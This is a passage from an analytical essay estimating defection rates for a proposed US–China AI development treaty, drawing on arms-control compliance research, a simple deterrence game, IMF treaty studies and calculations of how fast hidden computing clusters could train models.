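Floyd's second statement, on 17 February, gave coordinates for the two tiny tremors the network had recorded. Osugi notes in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026) that both points lie more than 100 kilometres from the test site. Norway's seismological foundation, NORSAR, put the strength of the events at 3 to 15 tonnes of TNT and warned that it could not fix their location because only one station, in Kazakhstan, had picked them up. Ben Dando, who runs NORSAR's test monitoring, told NPR that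 the ratio of different seismic waves was consistent with an explosion but that a natural event was still possible (*U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, 2026).

SWP takes the American claim more seriously. It uses an estimate of 10 tonnes and assumes that decoupling in rock cuts the apparent strength of a blast by a factor of 20 to 40, which would make the real yield 200 to 400 tonnes. That is more than legal experiments with conventional explosives would normally release. The paper suggests that the second tremor was the cavity collapsing. But a collapse should happen where the explosion did, and Floyd's two points are about 60 kilometres apart. The errors in locating such faint events may be larger than that, so the coordinates neither refute nor support the theory. Christopher Yeaw, the State Department official who presented the seismic data, spoke of "a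 singular explosion".

Whether the geology suits decoupling is also disputed. Decoupling works best in salt, where Liang gives a record seismic signal reduction of a factor of 70. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, think the area is suitable because it is a salt lake, but Liang points out that China's known underground tests there were in granite and other rock. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, adds that hard rock tends to crack and leak radioactive gas, which would reveal a test. Osugi knew of no report of such gas being detected. Rodgers and Bermudez also compared satellite images of one tunnel area from March and June 2020 and saw no significant change, though the site is large and a test could have been elsewhere.

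Kitov's study also shows why more sensitive detection isn't enough. He searched the network's data for 21 to 23 June 2020 by comparing signals with recordings of earlier events in the region. The official catalogue lists one event there for those three days, and it was too strong to be the alleged test. His method found 30, 12 of them on 22 June. Most occurred during working hours, which suggests mining, and he makes no finding about a nuclear test. A lower detection threshold makes it more likely that a small nuclear test is caught, but it also picks up many more blasts and tremors that a suspicious government could mistake for one.

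Some measures would reduce both errors. If the test-ban treaty were in force, the United States could ask for an on-site inspection, which Baker says would need 30 votes from the organisation's 51-member council. In *The CTBT at 30* (Kimball, 2026), Daryl Kimball, the director of the Arms Control Association, proposes voluntary steps in the meantime, such as extra monitoring stations near the old test sites and neutron detectors at the laboratories where the nuclear powers run small experiments. The Biden administration invited Chinese and Russian observers to the American site in Nevada, but both governments declined. On 30 September 2026 the United States set off conventional explosives underground to improve its own detection of small nuclear blasts, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026).

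Kimball said in October 2026 that nobody had independently confirmed the American charges against China, or similar ones against Russia, and that the civilian data on the 2020 event were inconclusive. American intelligence may have better evidence that it cannot publish. Unless it publishes that evidence, the event is a compliance concern, and an estimator should give it a probability rather than a yes or a no. Even a real explosion might not have been a deliberate breach. Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that a safety experiment could have gone wrong, as one did in Nevada in 1957, when it unexpectedly released the equivalent of 500 tons of TNT. If the charge is true, the public accusation came five and a half years after the test, about the median lag among the twelve cases above.

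## Correcting for which agreements states choose to sign

Undetected cheating makes the compliance record look better than it was, but even a complete record could mislead, because governments choose which treaties to join. Some members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, never wanted nuclear weapons. They comply without effort, so their compliance is weak evidence of how they would behave under a treaty that made them give up something they wanted. An agreement following the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's model would require that of at least the United States and China.

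### Why do states comply?

Abram Chayes, a former legal adviser to the State Department, and Antonia Handler Chayes, a former under secretary of the US Air Force, made the best-known case that states can mostly be trusted to keep their treaties. As Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, present it, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Nobody can bind a state without its consent, and treaties come out of years of bargaining, so what a state signs is already close to its interests.
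2. Once a treaty is in force, compliance is the routine. Recalculating costs and benefits takes time that officials don't have, and anyone in the bureaucracy who proposes an open breach has to overcome a presumption in favour of the rule.
3. Most breaches therefore have causes other than a decision to cheat. The wording is ambiguous, the government lacks the money or staff to do what it promised, or the change takes longer than the treaty allows.
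4. Sanctions are costly, hard to organise and aimed at the wrong cause. Clearer rules and practical help work better.

They give the 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals as a good example of incapacity. Four years after governments signed it, only about half the members had fully reported their consumption of these chemicals, and most of the others were developing countries that could not do so without technical help.

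An estimator cannot use this argument as evidence of a low defection rate, because Chayes and Chayes say that nobody can measure the general level of compliance. They ask how one would weigh Iraq's unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. Chayes and Chayes assume a tendency to comply because this helps them study how to improve compliance. They do cite the political scientist Robert Keohane, who searched two centuries of American foreign relations and found only forty interesting cases in which the government seriously considered breaking an inconvenient commitment. That count does not show how often the government broke its commitment in those cases.

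Chayes and Chayes's diagnosis fits part of the record well. Late destruction of chemical weapons and missing annual reports seem to result from incapacity or low priority. The diagnosis does not fit the Soviet biological programme, Libya's centrifuges or the 9M729 missile, where governments knowingly broke their commitments and hid it. Chayes and Chayes allow for such cases but consider them infrequent. In their article, published in spring 1993, they judged that compliance with the Non-Proliferation Treaty "remains high", but inspectors were reporting North Korea for breaking it that same spring.

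The reply came three years later from Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*. They accept that states mostly comply and that punishment is rare, but draw a different conclusion:

1. Governments choose from an endless range of possible treaties, and they seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to break.
2. The useful measure of a treaty is its depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Most treaties are shallow.
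3. In arms, trade and pollution, each side does best if the other restrains itself and it doesn't. The deeper the limit, the greater the temptation to cheat.
4. High compliance with shallow treaties, most of them unenforced, therefore cannot show that deep ones would survive without enforcement.

They give the example of a school board member whose district has cut orchestra rehearsals by 75%. She counts the wrong notes at its concerts and at those of a rival district that has kept its music budget. She finds few in either and concludes that rehearsals don't matter, but her district's orchestras may have switched to easier music.

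Both sides accept that states sign agreements that suit them. Chayes and Chayes see this as a reason for confidence, while Downs and colleagues see it as the reason the compliance statistics mean so little. They disagree about whether future agreements will require more of states than past ones did. An AI agreement that stopped the leading developers from training larger models would require a great deal more.

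Downs and colleagues' evidence on depth is strongest for the early nuclear treaties. SALT I froze missile launchers at about the numbers the two sides already had or were building. SALT II would have let each side's total of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70%. The later INF, CFE and START treaties cut much deeper with no formal penalties for cheating, which counts against their argument. They answer that the Soviet system was collapsing at the time, so these treaties may have required less of Moscow than they seem to. That is plausible, but it makes their claim harder to refute, since any seemingly deep agreement that lasts could be judged shallow in hindsight.

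They use the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s as an example of an ambitious agreement with many breaches, but some of the breaches they list are weaker examples than others. Japan's cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20%, but the battleship *Yamato* broke no limit, because Japan laid it down after leaving the treaties. Two American aircraft carriers weighed about 36,000 tons, over the 33,000-ton limit, but the United States relied on a clause allowing 3,000 extra tons for protection against air and submarine attack. This is the kind of ambiguity Chayes and Chayes had in mind.

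The best evidence for enforcement comes from oil tankers. From 1954 to 1978, an international agreement limited how much oil ships could discharge at sea, and actual discharges were three to thirty times the legal limit. Governments then required separate ballast tanks instead, which an inspector can see in port. A ship without the right certificate could be detained, which would cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect even though the tanks were expensive. The new rule was easier to check and carried a larger penalty, so the case supports both camps, but the checks seem unlikely to have worked without the threat of detention.

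### A game in which the limit gets deeper

A simple game shows how a limit that states can easily keep may become impossible to keep if it is made deeper. Two rival states agree to a limit of depth x, meaning that each takes x steps of restraint. A state gains 10 points a year from each step its rival takes and loses x² points a year from its own restraint. The loss grows faster than x because the state gives up its least important activities first. If both comply, each gains 10x − x² points a year compared with having no agreement. This gain is highest at a depth of 5, so neither state would want a deeper limit.

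A state that cheats still enjoys its rival's restraint but stops paying for its own, so it gains an extra x² a year. Suppose that its rival discovers this after L years and then suspends the agreement for n years, during which both get nothing. Let δ be the value today of a point received next year, here 0.9. Compliance is rational if the gain from cheating is no larger than the loss from the suspension:

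x² (1 + δ + … + δ^(L−1)) ≤ (10x − x²) (δ^L + … + δ^(L+n−1))

The table gives the shortest suspension, in whole years, that meets this condition. Seven years is the average detection lag in the twelve known cases described earlier, and fifteen is the average after allowing for cheating nobody has found yet.

| Depth of the limit | Yearly benefit if both comply | Extra yearly gain from cheating | Suspension needed if found after 1 year | After 7 years | After 15 years |
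|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 1 year | 2 years | 6 years |
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 1 year | 4 years | 32 years |
| 3 | 21 | 9 | 1 year | 6 years | None is enough |
| 4 | 24 | 16 | 1 year | 13 years | None is enough |
| 5 | 25 | 25 | 2 years | None is enough | None is enough |

As the agreement's depth rises from 1 to 5, its benefit nearly triples, but the gain from cheating grows 25-fold. Even if the rival responds to cheating by ending the agreement for good, the deepest limit that holds is 10 × 0.9^L, where L is the number of years before the cheating is discovered. That limit is 9 if discovery takes one year, which is deeper than either state wants, but only 4.8 if it takes seven years and 2.1 if it takes fifteen. Two states that expect slow detection would therefore do well to sign a shallow agreement, and an outsider would then see excellent compliance.

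The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. Downs and colleagues find it in a model of tariffs in which each side would charge 100% without a treaty. A mutual cut of 5% needs only two periods of punishment to hold, but even endless punishment can't sustain a cut deeper than about 37%.

Punishment in this game hurts the honest party as much as the cheat. At a depth of 4, each loses 24 points for every year of suspension, so the victim has a reason to forgive. Governments seem to feel this incentive. Chayes and Chayes point out that the Reagan administration called the Krasnoyarsk radar a violation of the ABM Treaty for years but never seriously pursued leaving the treaty over it. A cheat who expects to be forgiven will anticipate a shorter suspension than the table shows is needed.

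The game also leaves out any lasting gain from cheating. Under the depth-4 limit with discovery after one year, which is easy to enforce, a state that cheats gains 16 points and loses at most 216, if the agreement ends forever. If the secret project also yields something that no suspension can take back, and it is worth more than 200 points (a little over eight years of benefits from the agreement), cheating is the better choice even if the agreement ends forever.

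Whether advanced AI offers such a prize is a matter of belief. A government that expects the first superintelligence to bring lasting dominance faces this version of the game. A government that agrees with Scher and colleagues that such a system would threaten everyone, including its builder, would see no prize to win and would mainly want assurance that its rival is stopping too. The methods Chayes and Chayes recommend might be enough for such governments. The treaty would need both leaderships, and later their successors, to be convinced of that threat.

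### The test on a monetary treaty

Arms treaties provide little data for statistical analysis, so the most careful debate about selection concerns a monetary agreement. Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty commits a member to let people pay freely for imports and other current transactions with foreigners. Members choose when to accept this obligation and cannot formally withdraw from it afterward. The Fund does not directly reward members for signing or punish them for staying out, so a government that signs must have some other reason.

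Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, used yearly observations on up to 133 IMF members from 1967 to 1997. Before controls, countries that had accepted Article VIII restricted payments in 26% of yearly observations, compared with 76% for the others. After controlling for factors such as growth, reserves and borrowing from the IMF, she found that signatories were still up to 27 percentage points less likely to restrict payments. Her explanation was that signing puts a government's reputation with markets at stake.

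Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reanalyzed the same data to see when countries changed their behavior. The share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% over roughly the four years before they signed. During those years, their conduct was statistically indistinguishable from that of countries that had already signed. This fits the practice of the Fund's staff, who usually urged a member to sign only after it had removed most of its restrictions.

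Von Stein worried that some hidden trait, such as a government's commitment to liberal economic policy, led countries both to sign and to stop restricting. Ordinary controls can't remove the influence of an unmeasured trait, so she jointly estimated three equations, for who signs, when signatories restrict and when non-signatories restrict. The model also estimates the correlation between the unexplained parts of signing and restricting. Among signatories it was −0.53, so countries that were more likely to sign than the model predicted also tended to be less likely to restrict than predicted. Among non-signatories the correlation was weaker and could have been due to chance. With this correction, the estimated effect of signing fell to about 13 points, and von Stein concluded that the legal commitment had little effect of its own.

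Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied in the same issue of the journal with *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, arguing that a treaty can both screen states and constrain them. A demanding promise attracts governments that mean to keep it, then holds them to it when keeping it becomes inconvenient. Simmons and Hopkins would also credit the treaty with some of the improvement before signing, since a government may change its policies in order to be able to commit.

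Simmons and Hopkins raise serious technical objections. Von Stein's model includes a variable that predicts signing perfectly, which leaves the standard method with no valid solution. She had also changed several other things at once, including how the model handles the passage of time. When Simmons and Hopkins reran her model with the hidden correlations set to zero, the effect for a country one year past its last restriction was 16.4 points. Allowing the correlations reduced it only to 12.9. On that comparison, hidden selection accounts for about a fifth of the effect, and most of the fall from 27 points came from her other choices.

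They then paired signatories with non-signatories that had similar economies and the same history of restrictions. Of 66 signatories with enough data, they could match between 42 and 47. In the year after signing, signatories were 24.2 points less likely to restrict, with a 95% interval from 3.9 to 43.1. That is close to the original result, but matching assumes that no hidden trait separates the pairs, which is exactly what von Stein disputes. (Fuhrmann and Lupu's matched comparison for the Non-Proliferation Treaty shares this weakness.)

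The sudden drop in restrictions may also partly reflect countries meeting the condition for entry. In the year before signing, 66% of the matched signatories still restricted payments, and the Fund generally did not let a member sign while its restrictions were in place. This would be a real effect of how the Fund ran the treaty, but it would not prove that the promise bound anyone afterwards. An AI agreement could copy the condition by admitting a state only once its large clusters were in monitored facilities.

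Simmons and Hopkins showed that von Stein's correction was unreliable, but in their rerun of her model the 12.9-point estimate has a 95% interval of −3.5 to 28.5, so an effect of zero can't be ruled out. Every estimate is well below the raw gap of 50 points, although the figures aren't strictly comparable because the modelled effects apply to countries that had recently imposed restrictions. About half or more of the difference between members and outsiders seems to reflect which countries joined.

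### What 224 studies found

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 224 studies of treaty effects in every field and pooled the 82 of higher quality in a meta-analysis. Only trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian law, maritime affairs and security mostly had no effect. Enforcement mechanisms were the only design feature that showed potential to improve results in those fields.

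This is broadly what Downs and colleagues would predict, and the trade and finance result also fits Simmons's view that markets punish governments that break their word. But a treaty can have no effect without anyone cheating, because members can comply perfectly with a treaty that asks for nothing new. The review is therefore a poor guide to how often states defect, though it is a better guide to how much of their good behaviour is due to a treaty.

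Security treaties make up only a small share of the studies. Statisticians need many members, many years and some outsiders for comparison, and a nuclear treaty between two superpowers has two members and no comparable outsiders. The finding on enforcement also combines results from the five weaker fields. It would be risky to assume that what improves a human rights treaty would also restrain a nuclear power from secret military work, because the tools of enforcement are so different. Most of the studies are observational, so pooling them averages their selection problems without removing them. The review gives modest support for including penalties in an AI agreement, but no usable estimate of how much they would help.

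### The agreements that nobody signed

Selection also occurs because some potential agreements are never made. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2020) examines why agreements to arm less have been very rare in the past two centuries, even though both rivals would gain from them. When two rivals both arm, they usually end up poorer and about as secure relative to each other as before.

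Their explanation is that monitoring lets a state check that its rival is complying, but also shows it where the rival's forces are and how strong they are. The monitoring state can use that information to attack more effectively or bargain harder. An agreement therefore needs enough access to expose cheating, but not so much that the monitored state feels unsafe. If catching a cheat requires more access than a government can tolerate, no deal is possible, even if both sides would comply with it.

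Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in Iraq after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War. They estimate that these arms races account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. Iraq shows both dangers. American intelligence used the UN inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services, and in December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed some of the sites connected with those services. After his capture, Saddam told his FBI interrogator that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about American retaliation for keeping inspectors out. When he kept them out, he had no weapons of mass destruction to hide, so his case suggests that a government may refuse inspection while complying with the ban.

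Several proposed Cold War agreements are missing from the compliance record for similar reasons. In 1946 the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal to put nuclear energy under an international authority with powers of inspection, and in 1955 Nikita Khrushchev dismissed mutual aerial photography as spying. In 1963 a proposed ban on underground nuclear tests failed over the number of inspections. Had the superpowers signed such agreements with weak monitoring, they would probably have violated some of them, but the record contains no such violations because the agreements were never signed.

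The main exception is the Biological Weapons Convention, which the superpowers signed without inspections and the Soviet Union violated from the start. Though only one case, it is the best available evidence of what happens when rivals sign without the access they would normally insist on.

This theory is hard to test because negotiations fail for many reasons. Moscow disliked the Baruch Plan partly because it would have left the Americans with the bomb while others submitted to inspection. Governments can also use secrecy as an excuse for refusing limits they never wanted. The trade-off may explain fewer missing agreements than Coe and Vaynman claim, but even a few would make the signed treaties look easier to keep than the average proposal.

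### Which way the estimate should move

Most of these biases make past compliance look better than we should expect under a demanding AI agreement, and the correction for shallow treaties is the largest. The annual defection rate of about 0.05% in the big nuclear, biological and chemical treaties comes mostly from governments that gave up nothing they wanted, so it is far too low for a state that has to stop a leading AI programme. Rates among parties that once had or wanted the banned weapon need less correction. The great powers' rate of about 2% a year also needs less, but probably still needs some, because treaties like SALT I limited little that either side planned to do.

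Screening is also weaker for an agreement that needs particular members. The IMF could wait until a government was ready and let the rest stay out. An AI coalition without the United States or China would do little good, so the others would press a reluctant government to join, and the estimated rate of defection for the most important members should go up again. A government's conduct before signing gives some evidence of whether it would comply. One that had already halted its largest training runs would be less likely to defect than one that promised to halt them later. But the agreement would also have changed its behavior less, unless it had halted them because it expected its rival to sign.

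The correction for agreements that states never signed depends on the kind of AI agreement being considered. If both rivals had accepted its monitoring as adequate, it would have passed the same test as most arms treaties in the record, and no correction is needed. If leaders signed in a hurry with whatever inspections they could get, the record overstates likely compliance, and the Soviet biological programme becomes a more relevant precedent. The difficulty of agreeing on inspections also lowers the chance that any agreement comes into force. An estimator should keep that chance separate from the chance of defection to avoid counting the same obstacle twice.

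Stronger enforcement lowers the estimate of defection. Many past violators were punished lightly, so an AI agreement with prompt and credible penalties could achieve better compliance than the treaties it resembles. The reduction should be small for the United States and China, since nobody has found a reliable way to punish a great power that cheats. It could be large for smaller members that depend on imported chips, because suppliers could cut them off.

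## Which past agreements an AI agreement would resemble

The average party to the nuclear, biological or chemical treaties defected at about 0.05% a year, while the great powers broke or left their treaties with each other at about 2% a year. That fortyfold difference is larger than most corrections for hidden cheating or for states choosing which treaties to sign, so the estimated defection rate for an AI agreement depends largely on which past treaties it is compared to. The choice is also easy to abuse, because a supporter of an AI agreement can compare it to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and an opponent can compare it to the INF Treaty.

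One safeguard is to decide which traits matter before looking at which treaties share them. Compliance seems to have depended on whether outsiders could tell banned work from permitted work, how much an inspection would reveal, what a party stood to gain by cheating successfully, how many parties could cheat, and whether anyone would discover the cheating in time.

### Telling uses apart without seeing too much

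Political scientists have compared two dozen kinds of arms by how hard it is to tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and by how widely armies and businesses use it. The harder the uses are to tell apart, the more inspectors need to see. The more widely the technology is used, the more an inspection reveals about other things, such as unrelated weapons or trade secrets. When a technology has both problems, governments cannot check compliance without inspections that they will not accept.

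Military and civilian uses of a technology can become easier to tell apart over time. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles. The Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force, so the United States asked to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. The United States could tell them apart by satellite, so SALT I needed no inspectors.

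| Technology | Can outsiders tell military from civilian work? | How widely do people use it? | What governments agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles | Yes, since about 1970 | Few uses | Limits, checked by satellite and later by inspectors |
| Warships | Yes | Many uses | Limits without inspectors |
| Nuclear | Hardly, until a state builds a weapon | Few uses | Non-Proliferation Treaty, with inspectors |
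| Chemical | Hardly | Few uses in armies, many in industry | Chemical Weapons Convention, with limits on inspectors' access |
| Biological | Hardly | Many uses | Biological Weapons Convention, without inspectors |
| AI | Hardly | Many uses, and growing | No binding limits |

Biology, cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles and satellites fall into the same category of technology, and only biology has a ban. AI seems to belong in that category too, which is why the scholars who made the comparison expect attempts to control it to fail. By this comparison, the closest precedent for an AI agreement is the Biological Weapons Convention, which one of its sponsors violated from the first day.

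That conclusion applies to a ban on military AI. The draft by Scher and colleagues avoids part of the problem by banning training runs above 10^24 FLOP, whether a company or an army orders them. The agreement's technical body could authorise larger runs for activities it considers safe, such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles, and for those exceptions it would still have to judge what a model was for. Otherwise, inspectors would mainly have to determine whether chips were training a new model or running an old one, which is a narrower question but still hard to answer. The draft would at first give inspectors continuing physical access to the chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that tamper-resistant devices for remote monitoring would take two to five years to develop. The draft also asks governments to keep AI chips apart from other computers where they can, which might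 make the chips easier to monitor, as silos did for missiles.

The draft does less to address secrecy. For any run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers would have to show inspectors all their code and training data, and American and Chinese inspectors on site would both have to approve the run in writing. Computing centres also serve banks, ministries and armed forces. The Pentagon and the People's Liberation Army probably wouldn't accept this easily, and a government might refuse to protect unrelated secrets rather than to hide a violation.

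### What a cheat would gain, and who could try

The remaining traits separate AI from every older case in at least one respect.

| Trait | AI under the draft | Nuclear | Biological | Chemical | Great-power missile treaties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting gain from successful cheating | Possibly decisive, possibly fatal to everyone | Large | Doubtful for most states | Small | Small for a few extra missiles |
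| Capable parties | Two at first, probably more later | Dozens | Most countries with a drug industry | Most industrial countries | Two |
| What outsiders can see | Large computing sites, but little research | Some plants | Almost nothing | Stockpiles | Silos and submarines, but not warheads |
| Time a secret project needs | Days to months once it has the chips | Years | Months to years | Months to years | Years |

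There are few capable parties, which is a reason to use the great-power treaties as a model for an agreement between the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the two countries stopped development without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. An agreement between the two countries would therefore start as a bilateral one but soon have to restrain others as well.

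For the other countries, the Non-Proliferation Treaty is a better model. Most would give up a technology they could not yet build alone in return for access to its civilian uses, and would depend on a few suppliers. This dependence is stronger than it ever was for uranium. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest features. A small country that cheated could lose its supply of new chips without any use of military force.

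The ban on research looks more like the Biological Weapons Convention. In a post defending the draft, MIRI cites early research finding that about two-thirds of recent advances in AI methods needed less computing power than 16 H100 chips provide. Chip controls alone would therefore have stopped only about a third of them. MIRI proposes interviewing researchers and placing auditors inside companies, as the American nuclear regulator keeps two inspectors at every nuclear power plant. One of its staff guesses that if the 500 leading researchers stopped, algorithms would improve at about a third of the current rate. That would make the ban easier to police than biology, where tens of thousands of laboratories do relevant work. But MIRI admits that it has no settled definition of the research to ban, and that verification would get harder once AI systems could do the research themselves. AI systems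 have since taken on a growing share of that research.

An estimate of defection should therefore use different classes of past agreements for different obligations. The great-power treaties fit the training limit for Washington and Beijing, and the nuclear treaty fits it for most other members. The biological convention fits the research ban for everyone. A single average over all of these agreements would not describe any party's situation.

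### How fast a hidden cluster could work

None of these classes matches AI on speed. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, the largest cluster the draft leaves unmonitored, would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, where the ban begins. Larger clusters would take proportionally less time if their chips worked together as efficiently as those in a small cluster. The table extends the figures to larger hidden clusters on that assumption, and adds their view of how easily intelligence services could find a site of each size.

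| Hidden H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP | Could others find the site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years | Very difficult |
| 100 | 4 months | 32 years | Difficult |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 4 months | Probably |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Hard to hide |

A breach of the 10^24 FLOP cap would be easy to hide and quick to finish, but not very dangerous today, since the publicly available Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. A run a hundred times over the cap needs a cluster that rivals would probably notice, though perhaps not in time, because the run takes four months and the twelve known violations described earlier went undiscovered for about seven years on average. That hundredfold margin would disappear in a little over four years if secret research kept reducing the compute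 needed for training at the old pace.

MIRI guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring worldwide. It thinks this is likely too few to be a major concern, and it expects the number to fall as chips wear out. The low end of the range supports this view, but at the high end, a government that gathered all the missing chips in one place could perform 10^26 FLOP in under three days. The chips would more likely be scattered among smugglers, companies and several governments, so the danger depends on how many one government could collect unnoticed.

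Monitored chips create a different risk, which the table doesn't show. Under the draft, countries keep their large data centres and use them for permitted work. A government could expel the inspectors and start training the same day, and a million chips would reach 10^27 FLOP in about 12 days. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this and note that destroying the existing chips and factories might extend the time needed to a decade or more, but they reject the idea because it would also end the useful work. A large AI power would therefore resemble a country with a stockpile of enriched uranium, where inspectors know how much it has but may not be able to stop it from making weapons.

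### What 128 agreements show about oversight

Data from Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre help to show how unusual the draft is. In April 2026 about 60 researchers and students spent two days analysing the centre's database of 128 arms control agreements. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, sorts the agreements by how much oversight they provide. Some let an independent body verify compliance, some only ask states to report on themselves, and some only let parties raise concerns. Nearly 40% have no oversight.

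The draft agreement would have some of the strictest oversight, with a technical body, resident inspectors and two national intelligence efforts. Past agreements without oversight are poor evidence of whether states would comply with it. States may appear to have complied with those agreements only because nobody checked, and many of the agreements ban things that few governments wanted to do.

Wan and colleagues count 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s, one of which was New START. They infer that such agreements need mutual trust at a time when both sides feel very vulnerable. The INF Treaty does not fit that explanation well, because its inspectors were there to make up for a lack of trust. American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and checked what left the gate. Still, these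 counts suggest that much of the good record of inspected treaties comes from one decade, when Moscow was weak and wanted Western goodwill. China is in neither position, so estimates based on that record should assume somewhat worse compliance with an agreement signed now.

Two days is a short time to code treaties, so the details need checking. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a companion analysis of 99 verification provisions by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, reports that every clause forbidding parties to interfere with each other's satellites and other intelligence tools comes from a two-party treaty. But Scher and colleagues cite similar language in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has well over a hundred parties. The broader pattern is more reliable. Two-party treaties used the parties' own inspectors in 95% of cases, while treaties with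 many members used an international body's inspectors about half the time. The draft uses both kinds of inspectors, a combination with no close precedent.

An AI agreement would also differ from older treaties in practical ways. Inspectors at the nuclear and chemical agencies earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The chemical inspectors' procedures from 1997 still largely work, but AI changes so much every 6 to 24 months that its inspectors would have to keep rewriting theirs. An AI inspectorate might therefore start well and fall behind, so its early detection rate could overstate its later one.

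In the ratification study mentioned earlier, Andersson Sundén and colleagues found no significant link between a treaty's design and whether signatories ratified it. If anything, the share that failed to ratify was slightly smaller where verification was more demanding. This is mildly encouraging for an intrusive AI agreement, but the data include only agreements that governments were willing to sign, so they leave out intrusive proposals that failed in negotiation.

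An AI agreement's legal form could matter a great deal in the United States, where a treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Negotiators made the 2015 Iran deal a political agreement to avoid that vote, and the next president withdrew from it within three years. An AI agreement made the same way would be easier to start but would probably be more likely to end in withdrawal than treaties the Senate approved.

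### How the 2025 proposal would catch and stop a cheat

The draft is designed to shorten every stage between a suspicion and a response. Each party would list all its clusters above 16 H100-equivalents within 120 days and update the register at least every 90 days. It would give two weeks' notice before moving AI chips, even within its own borders. A party under suspicion would have five days to explain, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. Parties would have to admit a challenge inspection within 24 hours, and they would offer asylum to whistleblowers.

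The draft's weak point is its rule for ordering inspections. A challenge inspection, like the Executive Council's other decisions, needs both American and Chinese consent, so Beijing could block a visit to a suspected site in Sichuan. Under the chemical convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled this clause, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it. Yet no government has ever requested one, and Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari think that governments hold back when the suspect has a great power behind it. They propose that unusual computing activity should trigger inspections automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation. That would improve on the draft, because the two countries most able to cheat can each veto an inspection.

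If inspections fail, Article XII of the draft authorises "Protective Actions". A party with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence may sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize chips or bomb the data centre. It should normally try sanctions and the UN Security Council first, must publish its reasons, and must stop when the threat ends. The other parties promise not to retaliate. No earlier arms treaty in this record authorised such actions in advance.

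Scher and colleagues point to precedents, including the cyberattack that wrecked Iranian centrifuges around 2010, the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the strikes on Iran in June 2025. All of these attacks were on countries without nuclear weapons. Nobody has used force to stop a nuclear-armed state's banned programme, and an American president who considered bombing a data centre in China would have to weigh how China might retaliate. The clause would make enforcement against small members more credible than under the older treaties, but it would change little between the two leading powers, which can already threaten each other.

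Using force also makes verification harder. The strikes on Iran left inspectors unable to account for much of its enriched uranium. Bombing a data centre destroys the chips, but not any copies of the trained model that the government has already stored elsewhere.

The draft is similarly strict about withdrawal. During its year of notice, a departing party would have to hand over or disable its large clusters and chip-making machines. In a companion post on countries outside the agreement, MIRI cites the sanctions on North Korea as a model for dealing with a state that leaves, but the draft's own commentary concedes that those sanctions did not stop North Korea's weapons programme. It is also unclear who would collect the chips if the United States left.

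Scher and colleagues mention stronger devices that they leave out of the draft, such as switches that would let each country permanently shut down the other's clusters, or licences that chips would need from several countries to keep running. These would lower the defection rate between the great powers more than the threat of air strikes would, since either government could use them without starting a war. But they would also give each government power over a large part of its rival's economy, which is probably why neither would accept them soon.

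### Would Beijing sign in order to cheat?

MIRI says it hears the objection that China always breaks its word and would run a secret project. It responds by proposing verification and enforcement, which it calls "verification at gunpoint", rather than by defending China. It argues that leaders who believed even part of its case that superintelligence would kill everyone would accept very intrusive checks, spend billions on improving them, and threaten to destroy the computing sites of anyone who refused.

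The argument depends heavily on the belief that superintelligence is dangerous. If both leaderships hold it, neither has much reason to cheat and enforcement hardly matters. If neither does, they will not sign anything like the draft. The dangerous case is when one government fears superintelligence and the other signs for a different reason, such as slowing its rival. MIRI's reply covers that case only to the extent that inspections work against a party that wants them to fail.

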